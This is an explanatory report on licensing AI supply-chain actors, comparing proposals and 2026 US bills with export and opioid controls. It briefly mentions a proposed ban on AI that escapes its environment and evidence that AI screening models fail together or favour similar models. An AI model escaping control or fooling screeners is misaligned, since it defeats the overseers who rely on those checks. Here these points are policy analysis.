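# Licensing AI developers, deployers and users, compared with export controls and prescription drug controls

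## Licences, dual-use goods and the AI supply chain

Layered licensing controls a dangerous good by requiring different actors along its supply chain to hold separate licences. For example, the factory, the wholesaler and the shop that sells to the public each need their own. Governments have controlled weapons, goods with both civilian and military uses, and addictive medicines this way for decades. Since about 2023, lawmakers, AI companies and researchers have proposed licences for various stages of making and using artificial intelligence. Together, these would form a similar chain, with one licence for large amounts of computing power, another to train a model, another to build a service on the model, and perhaps one more to use its most dangerous abilities.

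A licence in this sense is permission that a person or firm must get from an authority before starting an activity. The authority can refuse or withdraw it. A click-through software licence is different because it is a contract about intellectual property.

### The AI supply chain

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, divides the AI supply chain into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users.

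The AI supply chain starts with specialised chips, and training an advanced model takes thousands of them. Nvidia designs 80 to 95 percent of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML builds all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print them. A regulator therefore has few firms to watch. It also helps regulators that a chip, unlike data or an algorithm, can't be used by anyone else while one customer is running it at full capacity.

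Most developers rent computers from a cloud provider, usually Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. These companies already measure each customer's use for billing, and they can cut a customer off at once. That makes them obvious candidates for know-your-customer rules, which require a seller to verify who its customers are and watch for signs of misuse. Banks have long had to follow rules like this. Presidents Trump (in 2021) and Biden (in 2023) issued executive orders meant to extend them to cloud providers.

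Data suppliers, the next stage, include web scrapers and firms that label training examples. Rules at this stage mostly concern privacy and copyright, so they matter little for licensing. Next are the developers, which train AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights". Some developers keep this file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and can then no longer control who uses it.

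A deployer offers a model to users or builds a service on it, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that screens job applicants. Curl and Rozenshtein place enabling platforms after deployers. These are the online marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks through which an AI system's output reaches the world. Someone using a chatbot to help make a weapon, for example, still has to buy the ingredients from a seller. The end user, the person or organisation that uses the service, comes last.

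The stages are roles, and one company can fill several. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business, gets training data from YouTube, develops models at Google DeepMind and deploys them in its Gemini products, which puts it at five of the seven stages. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that lawmakers should regulate by role, whoever fills it. In a chain of licences, a rule that each company must check the next is much less effective when both companies have the same owner.

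European law divides the chain differently. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, identifies four main roles: the provider that trains a general-purpose model, the fine-tuner that trains it further on its own data, the integrator that embeds it in a product, and the deployer. The Act's "deployer" is a professional user, such as a hospital that runs a diagnostic tool. In this report, the word means the firm that builds or offers the service, so the hospital counts as an end user. Teichmann also notes that the Act treats some fine-tuners as providers of a new model, with a provider's duties, but that it's unclear how much further training makes a fine-tuner a provider. A licensing scheme would have the same trouble deciding which links in the chain need their own licence.

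Precision is one consideration in choosing where in the supply chain to place a control. Limits on chips restrict medical research as much as weapons work, because both use the same chips. A deployer can see what its customers are doing and can block the worst uses while allowing the rest. But Curl and Rozenshtein note that controls near the user require someone to monitor and judge individual uses, and that this work may fall to firms without the money or incentive to do it well.

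### Licences compared with registration, reporting, audits and liability

Politicians and companies often use "licensing" for almost any rule that makes AI firms answer to the state. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes licensing from related forms of regulation. A licence authorises something the law otherwise forbids, and an official normally must review the case before granting it. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and clinical studies, then wait for a long review and sometimes a factory inspection. An export licence applies the same principle to a single sale abroad.

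Registration is much less demanding than licensing. Hadfield (2026) defines it in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* as a requirement to be known to a government agency in order to take part legally in some activity. She notes that the United States had no registration regime specific to AI, and has argued since 2023 for a national registry of the most advanced models. A developer would confidentially disclose to the government its model's size and training data, the tests it has run and the risks it knows about. The model wouldn't have to meet any standard to be registered. Business customers would have to check that a model is registered before buying it, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work.

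Hadfield's registry, though, would work partly like a licence. She wants the government to be able to suspend a registration, which would quickly stop businesses from using the model. Officials could not refuse a model at the start for failing a safety standard, but they could withdraw it later, as they could under a licensing scheme. Guha and colleagues warn that a scheme's label is a poor guide to how it works. American pesticide makers "register" their products, for instance, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves them, so the registration is really a licence.

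Registration must also be enforced to give the state accurate information. Sponsors of clinical trials must record their results in a federal database, but a study cited by Guha and colleagues found that almost 55 percent of sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Officials had avoided imposing penalties, although these could reach thousands of dollars a day.

A reporting duty is narrower still. It requires a firm to tell the authorities about certain events, such as an injury from a medical device or a near miss between aircraft, but gives the authorities no veto over the activity itself. An audit is a systematic check on whether a firm meets stated requirements. The firm's own staff, a customer or an outsider can do it, and its value depends heavily on who does it and whether there is an agreed standard. Auditing can be a condition of holding a licence, but an auditor alone can't forbid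 anything.

Under liability, someone who has been injured can sue, and a court may order the responsible party to pay. Curl and Rozenshtein put licensing at the preventive end of the range and incident reporting at the responsive end. Liability has elements of both, because the prospect of a lawsuit makes firms more careful beforehand. They also note that developers bear the initial cost of complying with preventive rules and usually pass it on to customers, whereas under liability the victim bears the loss and then has to try to recover it. Recovery is slow and expensive, and of little use if the harm is irreversible or the culprit is beyond reach. This is an argument for licensing, but it depends on officials being able to tell in advance which uses of a general-purpose technology will do harm.

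### A painkiller from factory to patient

The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) describes how the United States licenses the supply of opioids such as oxycodone. A manufacturer sells the tablets to a distributor, which sells them to a pharmacy. The pharmacy dispenses them to patients who have a doctor's prescription. The manufacturer, distributor, doctor and pharmacy must each be registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but the patient does not need to be.

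"Registration" is again a misleading word, because DEA registrations are licences by the definition above. The DEA grants one only if that would be consistent with the public interest, and it can suspend or revoke a registration, usually after giving notice and the chance of a hearing. The chain from factory to pharmacy is therefore a layered licensing scheme.

The aim is what the DEA calls a "closed system", in which only authorised people handle the drug and somebody can account for every tablet until it reaches a patient or gets destroyed. Several rules on top of the licences serve that aim:

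- Each year the DEA sets a quota for how much of the drug the whole industry may make, and a share for each manufacturer.
- A distributor or pharmacy that wants stock must put in a written order, and a copy goes to the DEA.
- Distributors must run a system for spotting suspicious orders, such as unusually large or unusually frequent ones, and must report them.
- The doctor may prescribe only for a legitimate medical purpose, and the pharmacist who fills the prescription shares responsibility for its being genuine.

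All of this is meant to prevent diversion, the passing of a lawfully supplied item to a person or use that nobody authorised. A pharmacist who sells tablets illegally is diverting them, and so is a patient who sells the leftovers to a neighbour. The Act assumes that some diversion will happen, and for certain opioids it requires the DEA to estimate the amount and lower the quotas to match. The DEA regards the closed system as ending, by design, when the patient receives the tablet, although a patient who passes it on can still be prosecuted for trafficking.

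The pharmacist is a gatekeeper, a private party that the law obliges to refuse suspicious customers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when to hold people liable for misconduct that they didn't commit but might have prevented. A gatekeeper's power lies in withholding something that the wrongdoer needs. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, explains that how freely a gatekeeper uses this power depends on who pays whom. An outside auditor who refuses to sign off on a company's report may lose the client, whereas a large company that polices its own suppliers is in a stronger position because it is the buyer. By that reasoning, pharmacies and cloud providers are closer to the auditor, since they lose a sale whenever they turn a customer away.

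A prescription monitoring programme is a US state database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. Prescribers and pharmacists can check it to see, for example, whether a patient has been getting the same drug from several doctors. In some states, a must-access law requires prescribers to check it before prescribing.

### Goods that cross borders

In export controls, a dual-use item is a good, piece of software or technology that has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Advanced chips are an example, and many abilities of AI models are also dual-use. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help a vaccine researcher or someone trying to make a biological weapon.

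A firm that wants to export weapons or sensitive dual-use items generally applies to its own government for a licence. Because the goods will leave its territory, the government asks the buyer for an end-use certificate, a signed statement of who will use the item and for what, often with a promise not to pass it on. The government may follow up with an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that the buyer is genuine or that the item is where it should be. In the United States, the Commerce Department can also impose an export licence requirement on a single company at short notice by sending it an is-informed letter.

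### Leaks and enforcers

The value of a chain of licences depends largely on where it can fail. Controls on painkillers can fail at the pharmacy or in the patient's home, and controls on arms exports can fail when a buyer signs a certificate it does not intend to honour. Adding licences makes a chain safer only if they catch things the others miss.

A chain of controls depends just as much on who enforces it and who pays for it. An agency that issues licences needs experts and inspectors, a distributor has to build the system that flags odd orders, and a pharmacist has to find time to question a prescription while customers wait. Curl and Rozenshtein would ask of any AI rule whether anyone can observe compliance, whether some agency has the legal power, expertise and budget to act, and whether the penalties are enough to deter. They add that certainty of punishment deters far more than severity.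 If they are right, a chain with harsh penalties and few inspectors will work poorly.

Writers on AI licensing have also looked to other fields, including drug approval, aerospace and nuclear power. Regulators in those fields mostly assess one applicant at a time, the maker or the operator, so those fields offer less guidance on what happens when a good passes from one licence holder to the next. Controls on arms exports, dual-use goods and prescription opioids each require several actors in sequence to hold a licence or sign a certificate, and each has a record long enough to study. The Controlled Substances Act, for instance, dates from 1970. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a tablet is gone once a patient has swallowed it, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them without limit. But AI's own record is short, since the American export controls on advanced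 AI chips date only from late 2022.

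## Proposals to license AI at several points

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called on Congress to create an agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for advanced models the same year. Both proposals focus mainly on developers. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that licensing alone would not be enough, especially if it applied only to the largest projects. Other proposals would require licences at several points in the supply chain, and some would extend them to users.

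### Licences for computing power, training and release

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is one of the most complete designs. It was published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for governments to prevent human extinction from AI, and it asks Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator that would issue three kinds of licence. The licensing thresholds are measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

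- A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The applicant would submit detailed plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be too dangerous.
- A cloud provider or data centre would need a compute licence if its machines can perform more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It would have to track its hardware and run know-your-customer checks.
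- A firm that wants to build an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, and would have to declare the purpose and the sector. Approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled one that already had a licence and added no significant capability. The firm would still need whatever approvals its own sector requires.

The compute threshold is low compared with the training threshold. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a site with about a hundred of them would need a licence. At full capacity, that site would take more than three years to train a model at the training threshold. The regulator would therefore know about most operators long before they could train a powerful model alone. But thirty sites, each just under the compute threshold, could train the same model in about forty days if linked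 efficiently.

ControlAI would also ban some capabilities, even in models below the thresholds. It would prohibit AI that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape the environment its developer set for it, or improve other AI systems. Nobody could build a system without a robust argument that it will stay controllable. The ban on AI improving other AI would seriously affect the industry because leading developers are already trying to automate much of their own research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A second version of ControlAI's plan, written for any country, would let the regulator withdraw a violator's licences, delete its systems and prosecute it.

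In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, proposes a different scheme, with separate requirements for hardware, training and deployment. For example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another to offer the finished model to customers. Smith also considers a single licence that the developer obtains at the start and keeps by following the rules, and a licence that applies only at deployment but depends on how the developer trained the model. He warns against regulating deployment alone, since a foreign state could steal a model from a badly defended data centre before its developer had applied for a licence.

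Smith would base licences mainly on cybersecurity and on tests for dangerous abilities. He concedes that the science of testing is immature and that developers discover new abilities in their models after release. He would therefore also require deployers to monitor a model's inputs and outputs once customers are using it. He thinks the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency could judge all this, provided that it has technical staff and can move fast.

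The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, describes a scheme in which the government would track and license hardware and the creation of advanced models, and would also license their "proliferation", meaning passing a model on to others. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned paper, sets out this design most fully. It proposes requiring a licence to gather more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and another for a training run above 10²⁷ bit operations, which at the time cost more than $10 million. (Each FLOP involves many bit operations, so this figure isn't directly comparable with ControlAI's.) Models would need an independent evaluation before release. Developers would face lighter requirements if they kept a model on their own servers, where they could fix problems later, and stricter ones if they published the weights.

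The paper also explains why three layers are needed. Anyone can upload a file anonymously, so a rule on release is hard to enforce unless the government knows who has trained a model, which requires knowing where the chips are. A chip licence would not be enough on its own, because the same chips also have harmless uses.

The paper acknowledges three remaining gaps. A determined developer could train a model in segments, each below the threshold. Someone who already has a powerful model can fine-tune it for a dangerous purpose with very little computing power. And once anybody has published a model's weights, a licence for modified copies would be practically unenforceable. Licensing therefore has to apply by the time the weights are first published to have much effect on an open-weight model.

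LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes, in short, that the US government could not build such a chain under existing laws. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president demand information from industry, which could help with tracking. In theory it also lets him direct scarce chips to companies that meet licensing conditions, but no president has used that allocation power since the Cold War. Export controls already require licences for sending advanced chips to China, and in June 2026 the government ordered export licences for two AI models. But these controls generally don't cover software that anyone can download, including open-weight models. As an alternative, the unsigned paper suggests attaching conditions to federal contracts and grants. The government is a big customer of the cloud companies, so it could require them to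 impose the rules on their own customers, including many AI developers.

### Checks on users

None of these schemes would license the end user. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts with the user because the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it. His example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer could also help someone make a virus that evades the immune system. Today's safety filters receive little more than the text of the conversation, which a malicious user can invent.

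Under his design, the AI company would sort its model's answers into categories by subject and risk, and decide what a user must prove to see each category. In pathogen biology, basic knowledge would stay open to everybody, gene-editing protocols would require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. If a user lacked the credential for an answer, the system would normally refuse and show which check was missing. Users would also find it harder to get around the restrictions by splitting a request into innocent-looking questions, because the sensitive pieces would need a credential too.

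Wybitul estimates that existing identity services could check a user's ID once for less than $2. That doesn't include the cost of the certificates or of building a system that can recognise sensitive answers.

He also estimates how often the checks would affect users. He searched the topic labels of one million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for words such as "virus", "genom" and "infect", and about 0.85 percent matched. He treats this as an upper bound, since a real system would restrict only some questions about pathogens, and compares it with an existing safety filter that wrongly refuses around 0.5 percent of queries. The estimate suggests that the average user would rarely encounter the checks, but it is a share of all conversations, and a working virologist would encounter them far more often. The data also cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude, not companies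 that connect to the model through their own software.

Strictly speaking, this isn't a licence, because a company rather than a public authority decides who gets access. Wybitul would use official certificates where they exist, and AI companies now run access programmes with some of the same features. He admits that linking users' names to their questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. The design also needs a company between the user and the model, so it can't work for an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

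The "AI driver's licence" is much broader. Anyone wanting to use an advanced system would take an online course, pass a test and show an ID, which might take five to twelve hours. An international body would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and AI companies would have to turn away customers without one. The course might well reduce careless use, but it would do less to stop someone willing to complete it in order to build a weapon.

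| Design | Computing sites | Training | Release of the model | Applications | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Licence, with customer checks | Licence | No separate licence | Licence, sometimes automatic | None |
| Smith | Licence | Licence | Licence | None | None |
| LawAI | Tracking and licence | Tracking and licence | Licence | None | None |
| Wybitul | None | None | None | Company sorts answers by risk | Credential for sensitive answers |
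| AI driver's licence | None | None | None | Company must check for a licence | Course, test and licence |

No proposal covers every stage. ControlAI's comes closest, but it does not require firms with an application licence to find out who their customers are.

### The bills of 2026

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The main bills on advanced models differ in what happens if the government does nothing. Under a licence, a model stays off the market until an official approves it, whereas under a power to block, the company can release the model unless an official objects, and the official must justify the objection.

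The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, whose sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, belongs to the second kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, register and pay for a yearly audit. Developers in the top tier, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

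The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the verifiers that assess AI models, not the developers. Before granting a licence, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would have to find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The under secretary would revoke the licence if models the verifier had assessed fell short, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because the methods can change as the technology does. The weak point is that the developer chooses the verifier, which gives the verifier the same reason to keep its client happy as any outside auditor. The bill tries to counter that with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing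 the licence.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and that happens in certain ways, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

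In September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other AI measures cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Meanwhile, senators were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised Reuters reporting that the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators hadn't published a text or settled how much power the government should have. They were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps,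 according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The draft would have overridden state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders opposing this and asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

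*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three of the newest and stronger proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from a bipartisan group of three House members. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden those on audits, transparency and incident reporting. Only the MONITOR Act is described as a full licensing regime, under which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The White House has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire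 outside safety auditors, so audits may begin before any bill becomes law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits rather than license them, and it would pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

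### Feasibility and concentration

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) made the best-known case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published that June. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the rule, and that the government would have to monitor data centres to catch them, which would get harder every year as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, had needed 384 chips for 60 days, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing would delay the spread of a given model by a few years at most, until too many people could afford to build it.

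The Falcon example is dated, but the argument about any fixed level of capability holds up well. It is weaker against a licence for the most advanced models. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that those systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counted only five to ten American companies that make them. Supporters can also reply that a delay of a few years is worthwhile. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* compares the scheme to nuclear non-proliferation, which is imperfect but still slows the spread of weapons. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses it to prepare, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks.

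Narayanan and Kapoor also feared in 2023 that licences would concentrate advanced AI in a handful of companies. Thousands of applications would then share one model's security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's hiring tool might face the same tool everywhere. They suspected that the companies lobbying for licences wanted this concentration, and they wanted a wide range of academics, companies and charities to build and test models instead.

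The two objections are in some tension, because a licence that nobody can enforce probably wouldn't shut out competitors. A partly enforced licence could still burden small firms that comply while dishonest ones ignore it. High thresholds reduce that burden, and the FRONTIER Act's spending tiers would spare nearly all start-ups the heavier duties. They don't help a university or company that wants to publish a powerful model's weights, since a regulator that takes the risk of irreversible release seriously might never allow it.

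### What should trigger a licence

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether drug-style approval could work for advanced AI and found that it fits badly in several ways. For example, the product being licensed is hard to define, and regulators may face harms whose probability nobody can estimate.

Most of the proposals define the product by the computing power used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, show how quickly that measure became outdated. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it uses more computing power after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count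 the computing power a developer used to generate training data with another model, or in a training run that failed and was restarted.

Regulators could instead license models that show dangerous abilities. But developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the public will depend on developers' own research for some time. Such licenses would also miss risks that don't come from a single model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or connect two models that are dangerous only together.

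One alternative is to regulate the company as a whole, covering its security, staff vetting and internal use of models as well as its products. The rules might apply to any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. This approach is compatible with licensing, since the same threshold could trigger a licence requirement, audits or a simple duty to disclose. Spending is much easier to measure than danger, but the rules would not cover a small firm that cheaply copies last year's best model, or a thief who steals it.

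The July text of the FRONTIER Act combines both triggers. Computing power determines who is covered, and money determines how much they must do. Officials could raise the thresholds, but not lower them, so they could respond if computing gets cheaper and harmless models cross the line. If developers find ways to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials would need a new law to cover them.

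Ball and Ramakrishnan are even more critical of rules on how people use AI, and their criticism is relevant to ControlAI's application licence. A 2025 Texas bill would have required impact assessments wherever AI materially affected decisions such as hiring. They argue that a small business might have had to write one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Automatic approval would reduce this burden, but every firm that builds on a licensed model would still have to apply, and the regulator would have to decide which applications were similar enough to approve automatically.

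### Free speech and the limits of agencies

Some licences could also fail in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and judges are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which block speech before publication. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses how these protections would apply to AI.

Mark and Scher's main precedent comes from arms export controls. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein needed a licence under US law to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed with him that source code was speech. The appeals court distinguished source code from object code, the version that instructs a machine and that people don't read. The case never produced a binding precedent, so the question is still open. By analogy, Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but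 probably not model weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody reads.

They conclude that courts would probably let the government require approval before a company trains a model, publishes its weights or sells access. Even if judges treated models as speech, they could uphold the scheme as an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards for developers who object. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, and academic work has particularly strong protection.

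Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects what people write with a model's help, and the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive speech as well as to produce it. A compulsory AI driver's licence for users would therefore be more open to legal challenge than a licence for data centres. Wybitul's credentials would be safer from challenge if companies adopted them voluntarily, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private firms.

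Administrative law may be a bigger obstacle than free speech. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance, so a licensing regime would need a new statute. The agency would then have to write its rules through a slow public process. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for each of its three main sets of rules. Models could change substantially before the first rules were ready. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out.

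## How a chain of licences leaks, in theory

An invented example shows when several checks, or gates, are safer than one.

Suppose some people want an AI service to help them make a biological weapon, and the company running the service has three checks. It verifies each customer's identity at sign-up, which stops 90 percent of these people. It asks for a biosafety certificate before unlocking sensitive answers, which stops 80 percent. Its staff compare customers' requests with their stated work, which stops 50 percent. If the checks fail independently, so that getting past one makes a person no more likely to get past another, the share who get past all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

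### Gates that fail together

Now suppose that the 10 percent who get past sign-up have all stolen the identities of real virologists. They pass the certificate check because the certificates are genuine, and they get past the staff because questions about dangerous viruses look like part of a virologist's job. The certificate check and the staff would still stop 80 and 50 percent of all the bad actors if each worked alone, but everyone they would stop has already failed at sign-up. So 10 percent get through, ten times as many as before, although every check is as strict as it was.

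Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about techniques for keeping AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten if they always failed in the same conditions. They use the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. They conclude that a fairly unreliable technique with unusual weaknesses is often more useful than a more reliable one that fails alongside the others.

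The same goes for licences. If the sign-up check stops 90 percent, adding a certificate check that people can pass with the same stolen identity still leaves 10 percent getting through. A staff review that a stolen identity doesn't help them pass would cut that to 5 percent, even if it stopped only half of those people.

The checks in a real chain probably overlap partly, and even a small overlap matters a lot. If 5 percent of bad actors had an identity that passed every check, and the checks worked independently on the rest, about 6 percent of bad actors would get through.

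Gates can share a weakness because they rely on the same document, or because one gatekeeper trusts another's verdict. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch criticises legal theorists for assuming that each gatekeeper could stop a fraud alone, when the lawyers, accountants and investment bankers who often work on the same corporate deal depend on one another. Tuch proposes reforms that would make them cooperate. Cooperation helps when each gatekeeper sees only part of a scheme, but it can also spread mistakes. A deployer that accepts a cloud provider's word that a customer is genuine will repeat any error the provider made. It would be safer for them to share evidence, such as what the customer has bought, and judge it separately.

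Gates can also share a weakness if they rely on similar software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If a cloud provider, a developer and a deployer all screened customers with similar AI models, one well-made cover story might fool all three.

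### Substitutes

Some people refused at a gate will turn to substitution, which means switching to something that does the same job but has no gate. Unlike diversion, substitution doesn't involve the controlled item. Suppose a fifth of the people refused in the example can find another AI model that has no checks and works equally well for them. The 1 percent who beat the checks are then joined by a fifth of the other 99 percent, so about 21 percent succeed.

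| Checks in place | Get past the checks | Succeed if a fifth of those refused have a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | 10% | 28% |
| Sign-up and certificate | 2% | 21.6% |
| Sign-up, certificate and staff review | 1% | 20.8% |
| All three, beaten by one stolen identity | 10% | 28% |

The sign-up check alone cuts success from 100 to 28 percent, and the other two together cut it by only about seven more points. Adding a fourth independent check that stopped 90 percent would bring the figure down to 20.1 percent. Keeping the original three checks but halving the number of people with a substitute would bring it down to 10.9 percent. So the number of checks matters less than whether they fail independently and whether people can bypass them all.

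The size of this leak depends on how good the substitute is. Someone who switches to a weaker model might still fail because it doesn't give enough help. Researchers have measured substitution among drugs, and open-weight models offer a real-world test of it for AI.

Controls can also increase the share with a substitute. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restrictions on chips and cloud services encourage those affected to invest in alternatives. They suggest that the efficiency of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, may be an unintended result of limits on Chinese firms' access to computing power. They also warn that where new suppliers can easily enter a market, rules that bind only established firms may send customers to less scrupulous ones. If half of those refused in the example had a substitute, more than 50 percent would succeed.

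### Honest applicants

A gate also refuses honest people, and these refusals can far outnumber the correct ones. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are bad actors. A gate that refuses 90 percent of the bad actors and 2 percent of everyone else turns away 90 bad actors and 19,998 honest applicants, so about one refusal in 223 is correct. If staff spent an hour investigating each refusal, ten people would need about a year to find the 90 bad actors.

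This is the base-rate problem. When bad actors are very rare, a gate that wrongly refuses even a small share of honest applicants will refuse more honest people than bad actors. For half of its refusals to be correct, this gate could wrongly refuse only about one honest applicant in 11,000.

Adding gates increases the number of honest applicants refused. If three gates each independently refused 2 percent of honest applicants, about 58,800 in every million would fail at least one. Independence helps a chain catch bad actors, but it also gives honest people more separate chances of being refused.

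Reviewing the refusals would help. If reviewers were as accurate as the gate and judged independently of it, they would uphold 81 of the 90 correct refusals and only about 400 of the wrong ones. But nine more bad actors would get in.

The problem is much smaller near the start of the AI supply chain. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so officials could study each application closely. Checks on users have to cover millions of people, nearly all of them harmless, so a refusal is weak evidence of bad intent.

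### The least-cost avoider

One principle for deciding who should hold a gate comes from tort law, the law on compensating people for harm. It places responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a deployer could prevent an accident with a $1,000 warning system, and the developer could prevent it only by retraining the model for $1 million, the deployer should be liable under this principle.

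With AI, people disagree about who that is. Herbosch, writing in Lawfare in 2025, favours the developer, who chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread the cost through prices. Solowey, in a 2024 commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a securities firm using a general-purpose model, for example, is better placed to prevent violations than the model's developer, because the firm knows securities law and may have a compliance team.

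The disagreement is partly about different kinds of harm. A developer can fix a fault in the model for every product at once, but usually knows little about the rules of each customer's trade. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks that when an AI system gives negligent financial or legal advice, the developer or the adviser may be the one able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For some physical injuries, he proposes a scheme like workers' compensation.

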